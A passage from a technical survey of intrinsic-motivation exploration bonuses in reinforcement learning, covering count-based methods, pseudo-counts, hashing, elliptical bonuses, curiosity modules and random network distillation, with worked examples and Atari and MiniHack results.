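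The guarantee also depends on the bonus shrinking with the square root of the visit count, N. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Kolter and Ng that no algorithm can have such a guarantee if its bonus never exceeds a fixed multiple of 1/N. After 10,000 visits, the agent's uncertainty is about a hundredth of its starting value, but a 1/N bonus has fallen to a ten-thousandth. The agent can therefore give up on a good action because of unlucky results.

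The guarantee does not extend to agents trained by policy gradients. Strehl and Littman's planner can compute that a long sequence of steps leads to an untried action and send the agent there directly. Tang, Houthooft and colleagues point out in *#Exploration* (2016) that deep reinforcement learning methods can give the bonus only after the agent has reached the new state. These methods therefore still rely on chance to get the agent there the first time. In practice, a count bonus draws the agent back to the edge of the region it has explored, and random actions have to take it further.

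### When no state repeats

Count-based bonuses only work if states recur. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (Henaff, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a household robot whose camera picks up moving trees outside the window, clocks and television pictures. These are irrelevant to the robot's chores but make every camera image unique, so each state has a count of 1 and earns the full bonus. If all the episodes in a batch are equally long, they earn the same total bonus, so the bonus has no effect on the update.

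A single irrelevant number in the observations can make a bonus based on visit counts useless. Henaff and colleagues tested a method called NovelD on MiniHack, a set of small dungeon tasks based on the game NetHack. NovelD gives a bonus only for observations that are new within the current episode. MiniHack's observations include a counter of time steps, so every observation was new, and the method failed completely. Counting only the agent's position solved a task that involves crossing several rooms, and counting the game's text messages solved a task called Freeze, but each approach failed on the other task.

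### Pseudo-counts

Bellemare and colleagues looked for a count that would be high for a new screen if the agent had already seen many similar ones. They started from a density model, a program that learns from the states visited so far and assigns a probability to any state. Let ρ be the probability of a state just before a visit to it, and ρ′ its probability just after the model has learned from that visit. If the model were simply a table recording N visits to this state out of n visits in total, these probabilities would be N/n and (N + 1)/(n + 1). Bellemare and colleagues imposed the same two equations on any density model and treated N and n as unknowns:

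ρ = N / n  and  ρ′ = (N + 1) / (n + 1)

The first equation gives N = ρn. Substituting this into the second gives n = (1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ), and therefore

N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

This N is the pseudo-count. If a visit raises a state's probability from 0.02 to 0.03, the pseudo-count is 0.02 × 0.97 / 0.01 = 1.94, as though the agent had been there about twice in 97 visits, and the bonus is β/√1.94, or about 0.72β. If the visit had raised the probability only from 0.02 to 0.0201, the pseudo-count would have been about 196 and the bonus about 0.07β. The starting probability is the same in both cases, but the second bonus is smaller because the visit changes the model's estimate less. One more visit changes the estimate little if the model has already learned from many similar states.

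The formula needs a density model that assigns a state a higher probability after a visit, since otherwise the pseudo-count is infinite or negative. According to *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), the model's rate of learning must also decline over time. At a constant rate, the thousandth visit would change the model about as much as the hundredth, and the pseudo-count would stop growing.

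Bellemare and colleagues checked the method on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. Their scripted player alternated between waiting and walking up the screen, for 250,000 frames each. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and grew with later ones, although the cars were in different places each time. It also rose slightly while the chicken was waiting, because screens with the chicken at the start and at the far side have features in common. The pseudo-counts were much smaller than the true counts, but they were correctly lower for the far side, which the chicken reached 1,285 times, than for the starting position, where it spent about 140,000 frames.

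The best-known result is on Montezuma's Revenge, where all the novelty-following evolution strategies of the previous section had a median score of zero. In 2016, most published agents also averaged close to zero and explored few of the first level's 24 rooms. Bellemare and colleagues' agent, given a bonus of 0.05/√(N + 0.01), learned to get through 15 rooms within 50 million frames, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames.

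That agent used Q-learning, which trains a network to predict the return of each action and can learn repeatedly from stored experience. When Bellemare and colleagues added the same bonus to A3C, a policy-gradient method, the agent scored far lower. Tang and colleagues see this as a sign that methods that don't reuse old experience make poor use of very rare rewards. The learning algorithm still mattered in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), where pseudo-counts combined with a stronger Q-learning agent reached 5,000 points within 200 million frames, matching newer bonuses.

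Keeping a density model up to date can take a lot of computation. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes an alternative by Lobel and colleagues that takes less, the coin-flipping network. At every visit, the algorithm flips several coins, records heads as +1 and tails as −1, and trains a network to predict the results from the state. Because the flips are random, the network's best prediction for a state with n visits is the average of the n results for each coin. The square of this average is 1/n in expectation, so taking the square root gives an estimate of 1/√n without an explicit count.

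### Merging states with a hash

Tang and colleagues merged states before counting them. A hash function turns each state into a short code, and the bonus depends on how often that code has come up. Their simplest version, SimHash, multiplies the state's vector by a matrix of random numbers and keeps only the signs of the k results. States whose vectors point in similar directions tend to get the same code. With k = 16 there are 65,536 possible codes, and a larger k separates states more finely.

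On the Atari game Frostbite, the policy gradient method TRPO averaged 2,869 points without a bonus and 4,683 with k = 256. With k = 16 it averaged 3,326, because there were too few codes to tell different situations apart. With k = 512 it averaged 1,117, worse than with no bonus, because trivial details of the image made every screen count as new.

On Montezuma's Revenge, the agent scored zero when its bonus was based on a hash of the raw pixels. Tang and colleagues then wrote a hash by hand that used the agent's position, the room number and the state of a few objects, all read from the console's memory, and the agent averaged 5,661. When they added the positions of the enemies in the first two rooms, the average dropped to 1,672. Every new arrangement of the enemies earned a bonus, so the agent neglected the other rooms and stayed at a distance from the enemies while they moved. Using random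 numbers in place of the enemies' positions lowered the average less, to 3,112.

The hash has the same role as the behaviour descriptor in novelty search. Tang and colleagues chose which differences matter by including the room number and leaving out the enemies, much as Lehman and Stanley did by describing a robot by its final position. Pseudo-counts require the same choice, because the density model also determines which states count as similar, though in a way that is harder to inspect. Bellemare and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't addressed where this similarity comes from.

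### The elliptical bonus

A hash treats two states as either the same or different, whereas the elliptical bonus allows for degrees. It describes each state by a feature vector φ(s), which is a list of numbers, and compares that vector with the earlier ones:

b(s) = φ(s)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(s),  where C = λI + Σ_i φ(s_i) φ(s_i)ᵀ

The sum runs over the earlier states, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a positive number that ensures C has an inverse.

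With two features and λ = 1, if the agent has visited nine states, all with the vector (1, 0), then C has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Another state at (1, 0) gets a bonus of 0.1. A state at (0, 1), a direction the agent has never encountered, gets a bonus of 1. A state at (0.6, 0.8), between the two, gets 0.36/10 + 0.64/1 = 0.676. Vectors with equal bonuses form an ellipse stretched along the direction the agent has visited most.

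Ordinary counting is a special case. If every state has its own feature, which is 1 in that state and 0 in all others, C becomes a table of counts and the bonus is 1/(N + λ). Its square root is close to Strehl and Littman's bonus. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) explains that the bonus bounds how wrong a linear regression fitted to the earlier vectors can be about the new one. The paper applies the bonus to a language model's internal activations.

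The features still have to be chosen or learned. Henaff and colleagues learned them by training a network to infer which action the agent took between two consecutive states. This training favors features that capture what the agent can influence and leave out what it can't, such as the trees outside the window. Their method, E3B, outperformed earlier methods across 16 MiniHack tasks without hand-picked features.

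### Lifetime and episodic novelty

E3B starts each episode with an empty memory, so it measures episodic novelty, which compares a state only with others from the same episode. Lifetime novelty compares it with everything the agent has encountered during training, as the archive in novelty search does for a whole population. A lifetime bonus rewards reaching states the agent has rarely visited and fades as training continues, whereas an episodic bonus rewards visiting many different states within one episode and returns to full strength at the start of the next.

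Suppose an episodic bonus in the small maze gives the agent 1 for each square it enters for the first time in an episode. The agent can get 12 in twelve steps only by taking the long way round to G. If it first goes two steps into the eastern dead end and two steps back, it can get at most 10. Each additional square along the correct route adds 1, and unlike a fading bonus, this one cannot wear off before the agent has found its way to the end.

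That works because the maze has only one long route. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) describes a case where it fails. Several corridors are equally long, only one has a reward at the end, and an episode is just long enough to cross one. Every corridor earns the same episodic bonus, so an agent that has learned to cross the wrong one has no reason to try another. A lifetime bonus shrinks as the agent revisits that corridor, so the agent moves on to another.

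They then compared the two bonuses on MiniHack tasks, counting either the agent's position or the game's messages. In MultiRoom, the agent has to cross several rooms with walls of lava, and the number of maps varied between experiments. Without any bonus, the average reward was close to zero on every task.

| Task | What they counted | Number of maps | Lifetime bonus | Episodic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
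| MultiRoom | position | 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| MultiRoom | position | 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| MultiRoom | position | 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| MultiRoom | position | unlimited | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Corridors | position | 1 | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| MultiRoom | messages | unlimited | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| KeyRoom | messages | unlimited | 0.97 | 0.89 |

When there are many maps, lifetime counts of positions combine unrelated places. The top left corner of a new map earns little because the agent has often stood in the top left corner of other maps. Messages mean the same thing on every map, so counting them over all of training makes sense. On the unlimited MultiRoom maps, switching from positions to messages took the lifetime bonus from complete failure to almost perfect success, with no change to the formula. Each average comes from only five runs, and some results varied a lot between runs, especially the episodic result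 on Corridors. Henaff and colleagues found that multiplying the lifetime and episodic bonuses was more reliable than using either alone.

### Compact observations and images

In *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025) tested how much lifetime counts depend on the form of the observations. They used MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds in which the agent sees only a window of 7 × 7 tiles. In one version, the agent received three numbers per tile, giving the object's type, colour and status. In the other, it received a 56 × 56 pixel colour image of the tiles. They trained agents with PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, for 40 million frames and ran each setting five times. They compared state counts with three other bonuses, which rewarded errors in predicting the next state, acting randomly, and developing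 skills that an observer can tell apart.

With the compact observations, the agent with state counts learned fastest on all four tasks. The hardest task was DoorKey, where the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal, and gets no extrinsic reward until the end. Agents trained with plain PPO, or with the bonuses for random actions or skills, struggled on this task. The agent with state counts visited the area around the key particularly often, although picking it up earned no extrinsic reward.

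Counting did not help the agent find the goal sooner in an empty room. Plain PPO first reached it after about 15,000 frames on average and the counting agent after about 18,000, though runs differed by several thousand frames. Many positions in that room look identical through the agent's small window, so a count of observations can't distinguish them.

For the pictures, Kayal and colleagues counted SimHash codes instead of exact observations. The results were poor on most tasks, even though they had replaced the 16 × 16 DoorKey room with an easier 8 × 8 one. The bonus for random actions, which doesn't depend on recognising states, did slightly better on DoorKey and FourRooms. They think the results were poor because the hash missed the features that matter for the tasks. This is plausible, since the pictures showed the same kinds of tiles and objects as the compact observations did.

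The settings may explain part of the drop. The codes had only 16 signs, the length that Tang and colleagues found too coarse for Frostbite, and Kayal and colleagues reused the value of β from the compact observations. A better hash might have made the counts useful, but finding one is much the same design problem as choosing a behaviour descriptor.

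## Curiosity as the error of a learned prediction

Counting requires a rule for when two states are the same, and simple rules work poorly on images. Another family of bonuses needs no such rule, because a program predicts what the agent will observe next and the agent earns a bonus when the prediction is wrong. The prediction can be checked even if the agent never sees the same observation twice.

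### Rewarding the model's mistakes

*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes the basic scheme. A controller picks actions, and a world model predicts the next observation from the current observation and the action. The controller receives a reward whenever the prediction and the outcome differ. The model trains on the same experience, so its predictions improve and the reward for that behaviour shrinks. The controller then gets "bored", as Schmidhuber puts it, and shifts to parts of the environment that the model cannot yet predict.

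Schmidhuber (2019) recounts in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)* that the first version, from 1990, passed gradients backwards through the world model into the controller to work out how the actions should change to increase the error. A policy gradient doesn't need this step because it can treat the error as an ordinary reward.

Prediction error and visit counts can give different measures of novelty. Suppose the agent in the small maze has taken many steps east, and the model has learned that each one raises the column number by 1. The model may then correctly predict a step onto a square the agent has never entered, so that square earns no bonus even though its visit count is zero. Conversely, a square where something complicated happens can keep earning a bonus after hundreds of visits. This is useful if the complication is a lock the agent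 could learn to open, but harmful if it is pure chance. Schmidhuber identified the problem with pure chance in 1991 and proposed rewarding the model's improvement, or learning progress, instead of its error.

### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

Randomness causes more trouble when a model predicts images pixel by pixel. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. No model can predict where each leaf will be, so the prediction error stays high and the agent keeps watching, even though the leaves do not affect it.

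Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) predicts a short description of the next image instead. It has three parts, all neural networks:

- The encoder φ turns a state s into a feature vector φ(s), in their experiments 288 numbers.
- The inverse model receives the features of two successive states, φ(s) and φ(s′), and predicts the action a that the agent took between them, the same task that E3B uses to learn its features.
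- The forward model receives φ(s) and a, and predicts the features of the next state. Its prediction is written φ̂(s′).

Each model has a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

L_inv = −log p(a | φ(s), φ(s′))

L_fwd = ½ ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

The inverse loss is small when the inverse model gave a high probability to the action the agent really took. The forward loss is half the squared distance between the predicted and the actual features. Pathak and colleagues trained the module to minimise 0.8 · L_inv + 0.2 · L_fwd. The bonus is the forward loss times a scaling factor η:

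r_int = η · L_fwd

The bonus does not include the inverse loss. Le Tolguenec, Rachelson and colleagues (2022) explain in *Curiosity creates Diversity in Policy Search* that the action is sometimes impossible to infer. In a maze, for instance, moves into different walls all leave the agent where it was.

### Why the module predicts the action

Suppose the agent in the small maze observes its column, its row and, at the eastern dead end only, a lamp that is randomly on (1) or off (0) at each step. A forward model trained on these raw numbers soon predicts the position perfectly. Its best prediction for the lamp is 0.5, which leaves a loss of ½ × 0.25 = 0.125 however long it trains. Once the model has learned the rest of the maze, the dead end is the only place that still gives the agent a bonus.

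The inverse model can infer the action without the lamp. If the column number went up by 1, the agent moved east, whatever the lamp did. Training on the inverse loss therefore pushes the encoder to represent the position but creates no pressure to represent the lamp. In the combined loss, the forward term even penalises representing the lamp, because an unpredictable feature raises L_fwd. If the encoder drops the lamp, the dead end yields no more curiosity bonus than any other familiar square.

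Pathak and colleagues divide the causes of change in an agent's observations into three kinds: things the agent controls, things it cannot control but that affect it, such as a car with another driver, and things that it cannot control and that do not affect it, such as moving leaves. They want features that cover the first two and leave out the third. Learning features by predicting the agent's action may not achieve this for the car. The car's position gives little information about which action the agent has just taken, so the encoder may drop it along with the leaves. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists this as a possible weakness of features learned from actions.

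Training the encoder on the forward loss alone would fail in a different way. Halving every feature cuts the squared error to a quarter without making the predictions more accurate. Le Tolguenec and colleagues warn that the encoder can end up mapping every state to zero. The forward model can then always predict zero correctly, so the bonus disappears everywhere. The inverse loss prevents this because the inverse model can only guess the action when all states have the same features. With four equally likely actions, its loss then cannot fall below ln 4, or about 1.39.

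### A contest between model and policy

The module trains to lower the forward error and the policy trains to raise it. Le Tolguenec and colleagues write this as

min over the module, max over the policy π, of E_π ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖

where E_π is the average over the transitions that the policy produces. Schmidhuber points out that generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones, have the same structure. There too, one network's loss is the other's gain.

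For exploration, the contest has to stay fairly even. Take a transition whose error starts at 1, and suppose that each round of training multiplies the error by q as long as the agent keeps passing through. The total bonus the transition ever pays is

1 + q + q² + … = 1 / (1 − q)

With q = 0.9, the total bonus is 10, and the transition still earns 0.35 after ten rounds. With q = 0.1, the total is only 1.11, and the transition earns 0.01 after two rounds. If the policy needs about ten rounds to make a new action likely, the fast model's bonus has almost vanished long before then. If the task gives no reward either, only random actions can take the agent somewhere the model has not yet learned. Le Tolguenec and colleagues expected a population of randomly altered policies to be better at reaching such places, which is one reason they used curiosity as the fitness in an evolution strategy. A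 model that learns too slowly is also a problem, because familiar places keep earning a bonus and the agent has little reason to leave them.

### Doom and Super Mario

Pathak and colleagues tested the module in VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom. The agent had at most 2,100 steps to find a vest in a map of nine rooms, and its only reward was 1 for reaching the vest. They trained the agent with A3C.

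When the agent started 270 steps from the vest by the shortest route, plain A3C never learned the task, while A3C with the module succeeded in every run. A version that predicted pixels did about as well as the full module. At 350 steps, plain A3C and the pixel version failed in every run, while the full module reached a perfect score in 66% of its runs, or two of the three that each method had. Random bonuses never led an agent to the vest, even from the nearer start, so the module was doing more than perturbing the policy at random.

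They then replaced 40% of the image with white noise. The full module still achieved a perfect score from the nearer start, while the pixel version did much worse. This is good evidence that the inverse model filters out noise unrelated to the agent. But the agent couldn't influence this noise, and Burda and colleagues later showed that a television whose channels the agent can change is harder to filter out.

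In *Super Mario Bros.* the agent trained on the bonus alone, without the game's reward. It got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to kill or dodge enemies. It could not pass a pit 38% of the way through, because jumping the pit takes a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. An agent that keeps falling in never observes what lies beyond, so neither this bonus nor a count-based one can guide it across.

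The policy from the first level was then tried on the next two. The table gives the average distance Mario covered.

| Training | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only, then frozen | 31.9 | 319.3 |
| Level 1, then 1.5 million iterations on the new level | 466 | 97.5 |
| New level only, 1.5 million iterations | 399.7 | 11.8 |
| New level only, longer (3.5 or 5 million) | 455.5 | 42.2 |

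Level 3 looks like Level 1, and the frozen policy did far better there than agents trained on Level 3 from scratch. Level 2 is set at night and looks quite different, so the frozen policy failed there, but the policy adapted with further training.

On Level 3, further training on curiosity made the policy much worse, and the agent lost skills it had already acquired. Pathak and colleagues attribute this to an obstacle the agent couldn't get past. The module already predicted everything before the obstacle, so the bonus was almost zero and the policy slowly degenerated. They call this a "curiosity blockade". One would expect this failure when the model gets ahead of the policy in their contest.

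### Fifty-four environments without a reward

Burda and colleagues used PPO to train agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, and recorded the game's score only to evaluate the agents. They also compared several encoders. Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere. Agents outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games when the encoder was trained to predict actions, as in the ICM, and in 70% when it had fixed random weights.

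Burda and colleagues explain the success of random features partly by their stability. When the encoder keeps learning, the forward model's prediction targets keep changing. A fixed encoder also can't collapse. It may lose important information, but this seems to matter little in games with simple graphics. In a small comparison, trained features transferred better to new Mario levels than random ones.

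Running more copies of *Super Mario Bros.* in parallel helped a great deal. With 2,048 copies instead of 128, the agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. In a version of Pong where curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies became so long that they broke the emulator.

Even with the better encoder, however, the curious agent failed to beat random play, a weak baseline, in a quarter of the games. In some, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, it could do worse than random. In ordinary Pong, episodes kept getting longer while the score levelled off, because the agent was maximising bounces rather than points.

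Burda and colleagues also combined curiosity with the game's reward in a few experiments. In a nine-room maze with a reward only at the goal, plain PPO never found the goal, while agents with a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. On five Atari games with sparse rewards, the bonus raised the average score on four, mostly by a small amount. On Venture the average rose from 0 to 416 because one run out of three succeeded, and on Private Eye it fell from about 5,020 to 3,037. They had not tuned the weight of the bonus.

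### Why staying alive is interesting in a game

If the return stops when the player dies, any bonus that is always positive rewards survival, because a longer episode accumulates more of it. Burda and colleagues note that a reward of 1 for every step survived is enough for an agent to score highly in Breakout, where the player keeps a ball in the air to knock out bricks. To remove this incentive, they hid the end of the episode from the learning algorithm, so that death counted as just another transition, back to the start of the game.

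The agents still learned to avoid dying, because the start of a game is its most familiar part. If new territory gives a reward of 1 per step and the opening gives 0.1, an agent that dies loses 0.9 per step until it gets back to where it was. In Breakout, the same skill keeps the agent alive, scores points and produces unfamiliar screens. The pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated the longer the agent plays, and losing the last life restores the full wall, which the model predicts best.

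Curious agents can score highly without an external reward partly because of how the games are designed. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers arrange new sights as a reward for progress. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) points out that in *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, an agent has to collect some of the game's rewards, such as a key, before it can enter new rooms. *Experience enrichment based task independent reward model* (2017) had predicted on similar grounds that a purely curious agent would learn to play certain games.

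*SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) tested curiosity in environments where surprising things happen regardless of what the agent does. In Tetris, new pieces keep piling up, and agents with the ICM or another novelty bonus made increasingly varied heaps of blocks instead of clearing rows. Their scores got worse during training. A simulated humanoid with a novelty bonus jumped off a cliff, since it could fall in many different ways. An agent with the opposite reward, for reaching familiar states, learned to play Tetris almost perfectly. Berseth and colleagues picked these tasks to suit their own method, and they found that most Atari games are not like this. Still, the results show that whether novelty is positively or negatively related to success depends on the environment.

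Even within games, the variety of an agent's observations is only loosely related to its score. *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (Matusch, Ba and Hafner, 2020) compared agents in three Atari games and Minecraft, and found that this variety had a correlation of 0.54 with score and 0.89 with similarity to human players. The second correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because similarity was measured by how many of the same screens the agent and the humans had reached, which also favours agents that reach many screens.

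*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) tested agents with two kinds of intrinsic reward in an open-world game that generates a new map for every episode. The agents scored below adult players on every measure of exploration, and below an agent trained on the game's own reward on most measures. In *GameBoyWorlds*, Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026) consider Game Boy games such as *Pokémon* too complex to finish on curiosity alone. They used a novelty bonus to find unusual stretches of play, from which a vision-language model wrote guides for itself. The guides improved task completion by 22% on some games and reduced it by 30% in the worst case.

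## Random network distillation

A forward model can be wrong because the agent is somewhere new, but also because the next state depends on chance. Random network distillation (RND) instead gives the predictor a question whose answer is always the same for the same observation. Burda, Edwards, Storkey and Klimov proposed the method in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, and it needs two neural networks. The target network f turns an observation into a list of numbers. Its weights are random and never change, so the numbers mean nothing in particular. The predictor network f̂ trains to output the same numbers for observations the agent has visited. The bonus for reaching state s′ is the squared error

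r_int = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

As the predictor gets better at copying the target on familiar observations, their bonus shrinks. Unfamiliar observations still tend to produce a large error.

### Why the error falls on familiar inputs

Prediction errors can come from too little training data, from chance, from a model that lacks the information or capacity to get the answer right, or from training that fails to find the best available model. Only a lack of data indicates novelty. RND rules out chance and insufficient capacity as causes, because the target's output depends only on the observation and the predictor is large enough to reproduce it. (Endless noise in the observation itself can still keep the error high.)

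Suppose that each state has two features and that both networks are linear with a single output. The target computes 3x₁ + 2x₂, while the predictor starts with both weights at zero. The agent visits only states with the features (1, 0). At each visit, gradient descent changes the predictor's weights by

Δw = −α · (prediction − target) · (x₁, x₂)

Since x₂ is 0, the second weight never changes. With a step size α of 0.5, the first weight goes from 0 to 1.5, 2.25, 2.625 and so on towards 3.

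| State | Error before training | Error after ten visits to (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 9 | 0.00001 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 11.56 | 2.57 |
| (0, 1) | 4 | 4 |

The predictor is now accurate along the first feature, but its error along the second is unchanged. The state that combines both features has therefore lost only the part of its error that came from the first.

One weakness is that equally new states can get different bonuses, as the three states in the example did at the start. If the target's second weight had happened to be 0.1, the state (0, 1) would have had an error of 0.01 and looked familiar before the agent visited it. Real RND networks have many outputs, each with its own random weights, so an accidental match on all of them is unlikely.

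Real networks are not linear, but very wide ones train almost as if they were. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, show that in the limit of infinite width the error ε at an input x changes during training according to

dε(x)/dt = −Σ_i Θ(x, x_i) ε(x_i)

The sum runs over the training inputs x_i, and Θ is the network's fixed measure of similarity between two inputs. In the linear example, Θ is the dot product, which is 0 for (0, 1) and (1, 0). Training on one input therefore changes the error at similar inputs but not at dissimilar ones.

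Zanger and colleagues also prove that, after training, the expected squared error is proportional to the variance among the outputs of many networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The bonus thus estimates how much the outputs of networks that match on the agent's past experience would differ on a new state. RND's designers had argued informally for this link, based on *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), where each network in a group has a fixed random function added to its output. The proof covers only infinitely wide networks, but in a small test the two quantities also grew closer as the networks got wider.

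Random network distillation would fail if the predictor recovered the target's weights, because the error would then be zero everywhere. Burda's team tested for this with images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on zeros and one other digit, varying the proportions but keeping the total number of images constant. The error on new images of the other digit was high when the predictor had trained on few examples of it, and fell as that number rose. Ordinary gradient training evidently doesn't generalise far enough to ruin the method.

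### How the error relates to visit counts

The RND error usually falls as visits accumulate, but it isn't a count. In the linear example, it drops to a quarter of its previous value with every visit, much faster than 1/√N, and the rate depends on the step size. A predictor trained until it stopped improving would have no error at any visited state, whether the agent had been there once or a thousand times. RND can distinguish those cases only because the predictor's training is always incomplete.

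Adding noise to the target gives the prediction error a term that depends on the visit count. Suppose the target's output for a state varies randomly between visits, with variance σ². As in the coin-flipping network, the predictor's best prediction after n visits is the average of the n outputs, so its expected squared error is σ²/n. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) uses such a target and splits the error into this count term and a term for the predictor's distance from its best prediction. In plain RND, σ² is zero, so only the second term remains.

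*Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) trains one predictor on several random target networks, which makes the predictor work as a pseudo-count and addresses the uneven starting bonuses. The method outperformed RND on Montezuma's Revenge and two other Atari games.

### Turning the error into a usable reward

Burda's team combined the bonus with PPO, typically running 128 copies of a game in parallel. One round of training has four steps:

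1. Play each copy for 128 steps, recording the game's reward and the RND error.
2. Divide the errors by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic return.
3. Calculate how far the extrinsic and intrinsic returns each exceed their predicted values, and add the two results with weights of 2 and 1.
4. Update the policy using this sum, and train the predictor on a random quarter of the observations.

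The division in step 2 is there because prediction errors differ greatly in size between games and between stages of training. Without it, each game would need its own weight for the bonus.

The observations need rescaling too, because the target's weights are frozen and can't adapt to the data. If the inputs from two rooms differ only slightly, the target's outputs for them will be almost identical, and a predictor trained on one room will also be accurate on the other. The algorithm therefore subtracts each pixel's running mean, divides by its running standard deviation and clips the result to between −5 and 5. A random agent plays briefly beforehand to supply the first estimates of the mean and standard deviation.

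When many copies of the environment run in parallel, training the predictor on a small fraction of the data keeps it from learning faster than the policy. With 1,024 copies, Burda's team used only about 3% of the data for the predictor. Policies trained with more copies then earned higher scores after a similar number of updates. The team describes the temporary bonuses as stepping stones to nearby novel states.

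### Carrying novelty past the end of a game

In RND, the network that predicts PPO's returns has two outputs, one for extrinsic returns and one for intrinsic returns. The total return is the sum of the two, so the predictions can be added. Separate predictions let the algorithm treat the end of a game differently for each kind of reward.

The extrinsic return stops when the game ends, but the intrinsic return continues into the next game, as in the earlier Atari experiments with curiosity alone. Suppose an agent can attempt a jump that has a one in five chance of reaching a secret room with bonuses worth 10 and otherwise kills it, while staying put is worth 3. If death cuts off all future bonuses, the jump is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the agent stays where it is. If the agent can expect bonuses worth 2.5 after restarting, the jump is worth 2 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 4, so it jumps. The extrinsic return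 has to stop when the game ends because otherwise the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat.

The two returns can also have different discount factors. Rewards in Montezuma's Revenge can be hundreds of steps apart even with perfect play. A reward 500 steps away keeps 61% of its value with γ = 0.999 but less than 1% with γ = 0.99. Raising the extrinsic discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved performance, but then raising the intrinsic one too reduced it.

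The evidence for the other choices is mixed. Carrying novelty returns across games led agents to more rooms, but it hardly changed their average score when they also received the game's reward. Predicting the novelty and reward returns separately had no benefit of its own, and a single prediction did slightly better when both returns stopped at the end of the game.

### Scores on Montezuma's Revenge

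Without extrinsic reward, RND agents consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one run found 21. The table gives average scores for agents that also received the game's reward. The forward-model agent differed from RND only in its predictor, which took the current observation and the action and predicted the random features of the next observation.

| Game | RND | PPO without a bonus | Forward-model bonus | Average human |
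|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

In 2018, RND became the first method to beat the average human on Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Most experiments ran for about two billion frames. In the best run, the agent visited all 24 rooms, completed the first level once and scored 17,500. Results varied a lot between runs, probably because they depend heavily on a few choices, such as whether the agent leaves the first room to the left or the right. The bonus made little or no difference on Pitfall! and Solaris.

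RND agents rarely completed the first level because they used its keys too early. The level has four keys and six doors, and every door uses up a key. According to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), the player must collect at least three keys, save two of them until the third-to-last room and visit at least 15 rooms. Opening an earlier door earns points immediately, and the bonus for carrying an unused key was too small to outweigh those points. Burda's team concluded that RND handles local exploration, such as deciding whether to touch an object, but not decisions that must be coordinated over a long stretch of play.

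### What has changed since 2018

RND's success was probably only partly due to its bonus. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* tested the bonus without RND's other techniques and found that it did no better than pseudo-counts. Some newer bonuses are also faster. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports that a bonus for learning progress produced non-trivial scores on Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million.

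The biggest improvement came from keeping the RND error but no longer training a policy to maximize it. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) run a population of game copies with random actions, each held for several steps. The algorithm regularly picks the surviving copy with the most points, using the RND error to break ties, and restarts the dead copies from its saved position. Points are rare in these games, so the RND error often determines which copy is picked. They then train a policy with PPO, starting near the end of a successful game and moving the starting point back as the policy improves.

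On Montezuma's Revenge, the search found games averaging 98,249 points within 400 million frames, and the trained policies averaged 196,312. On Pitfall!, where RND had scored −3, the trained policies averaged 101,972. The search failed on Montezuma's Revenge when Mhammedi and Cohan removed the RND error, so the error evidently helped guide it to new places. Training a policy to follow the error seems to have been the slow part. But the comparison favours the search, which can return to any saved position, while an ordinary RND agent must play its way back after every death. The method also gives up gradient training during exploration, so it resembles an evolving population more than a bonus.

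### The same two networks in novelty search

The closest link to novelty search is BR-NS, in which Salehi and colleagues apply RND's pair of networks to behaviour descriptors instead of observations. A fixed random network ξ* and a trainable network ξ both receive the descriptor b, and the novelty of a behaviour is

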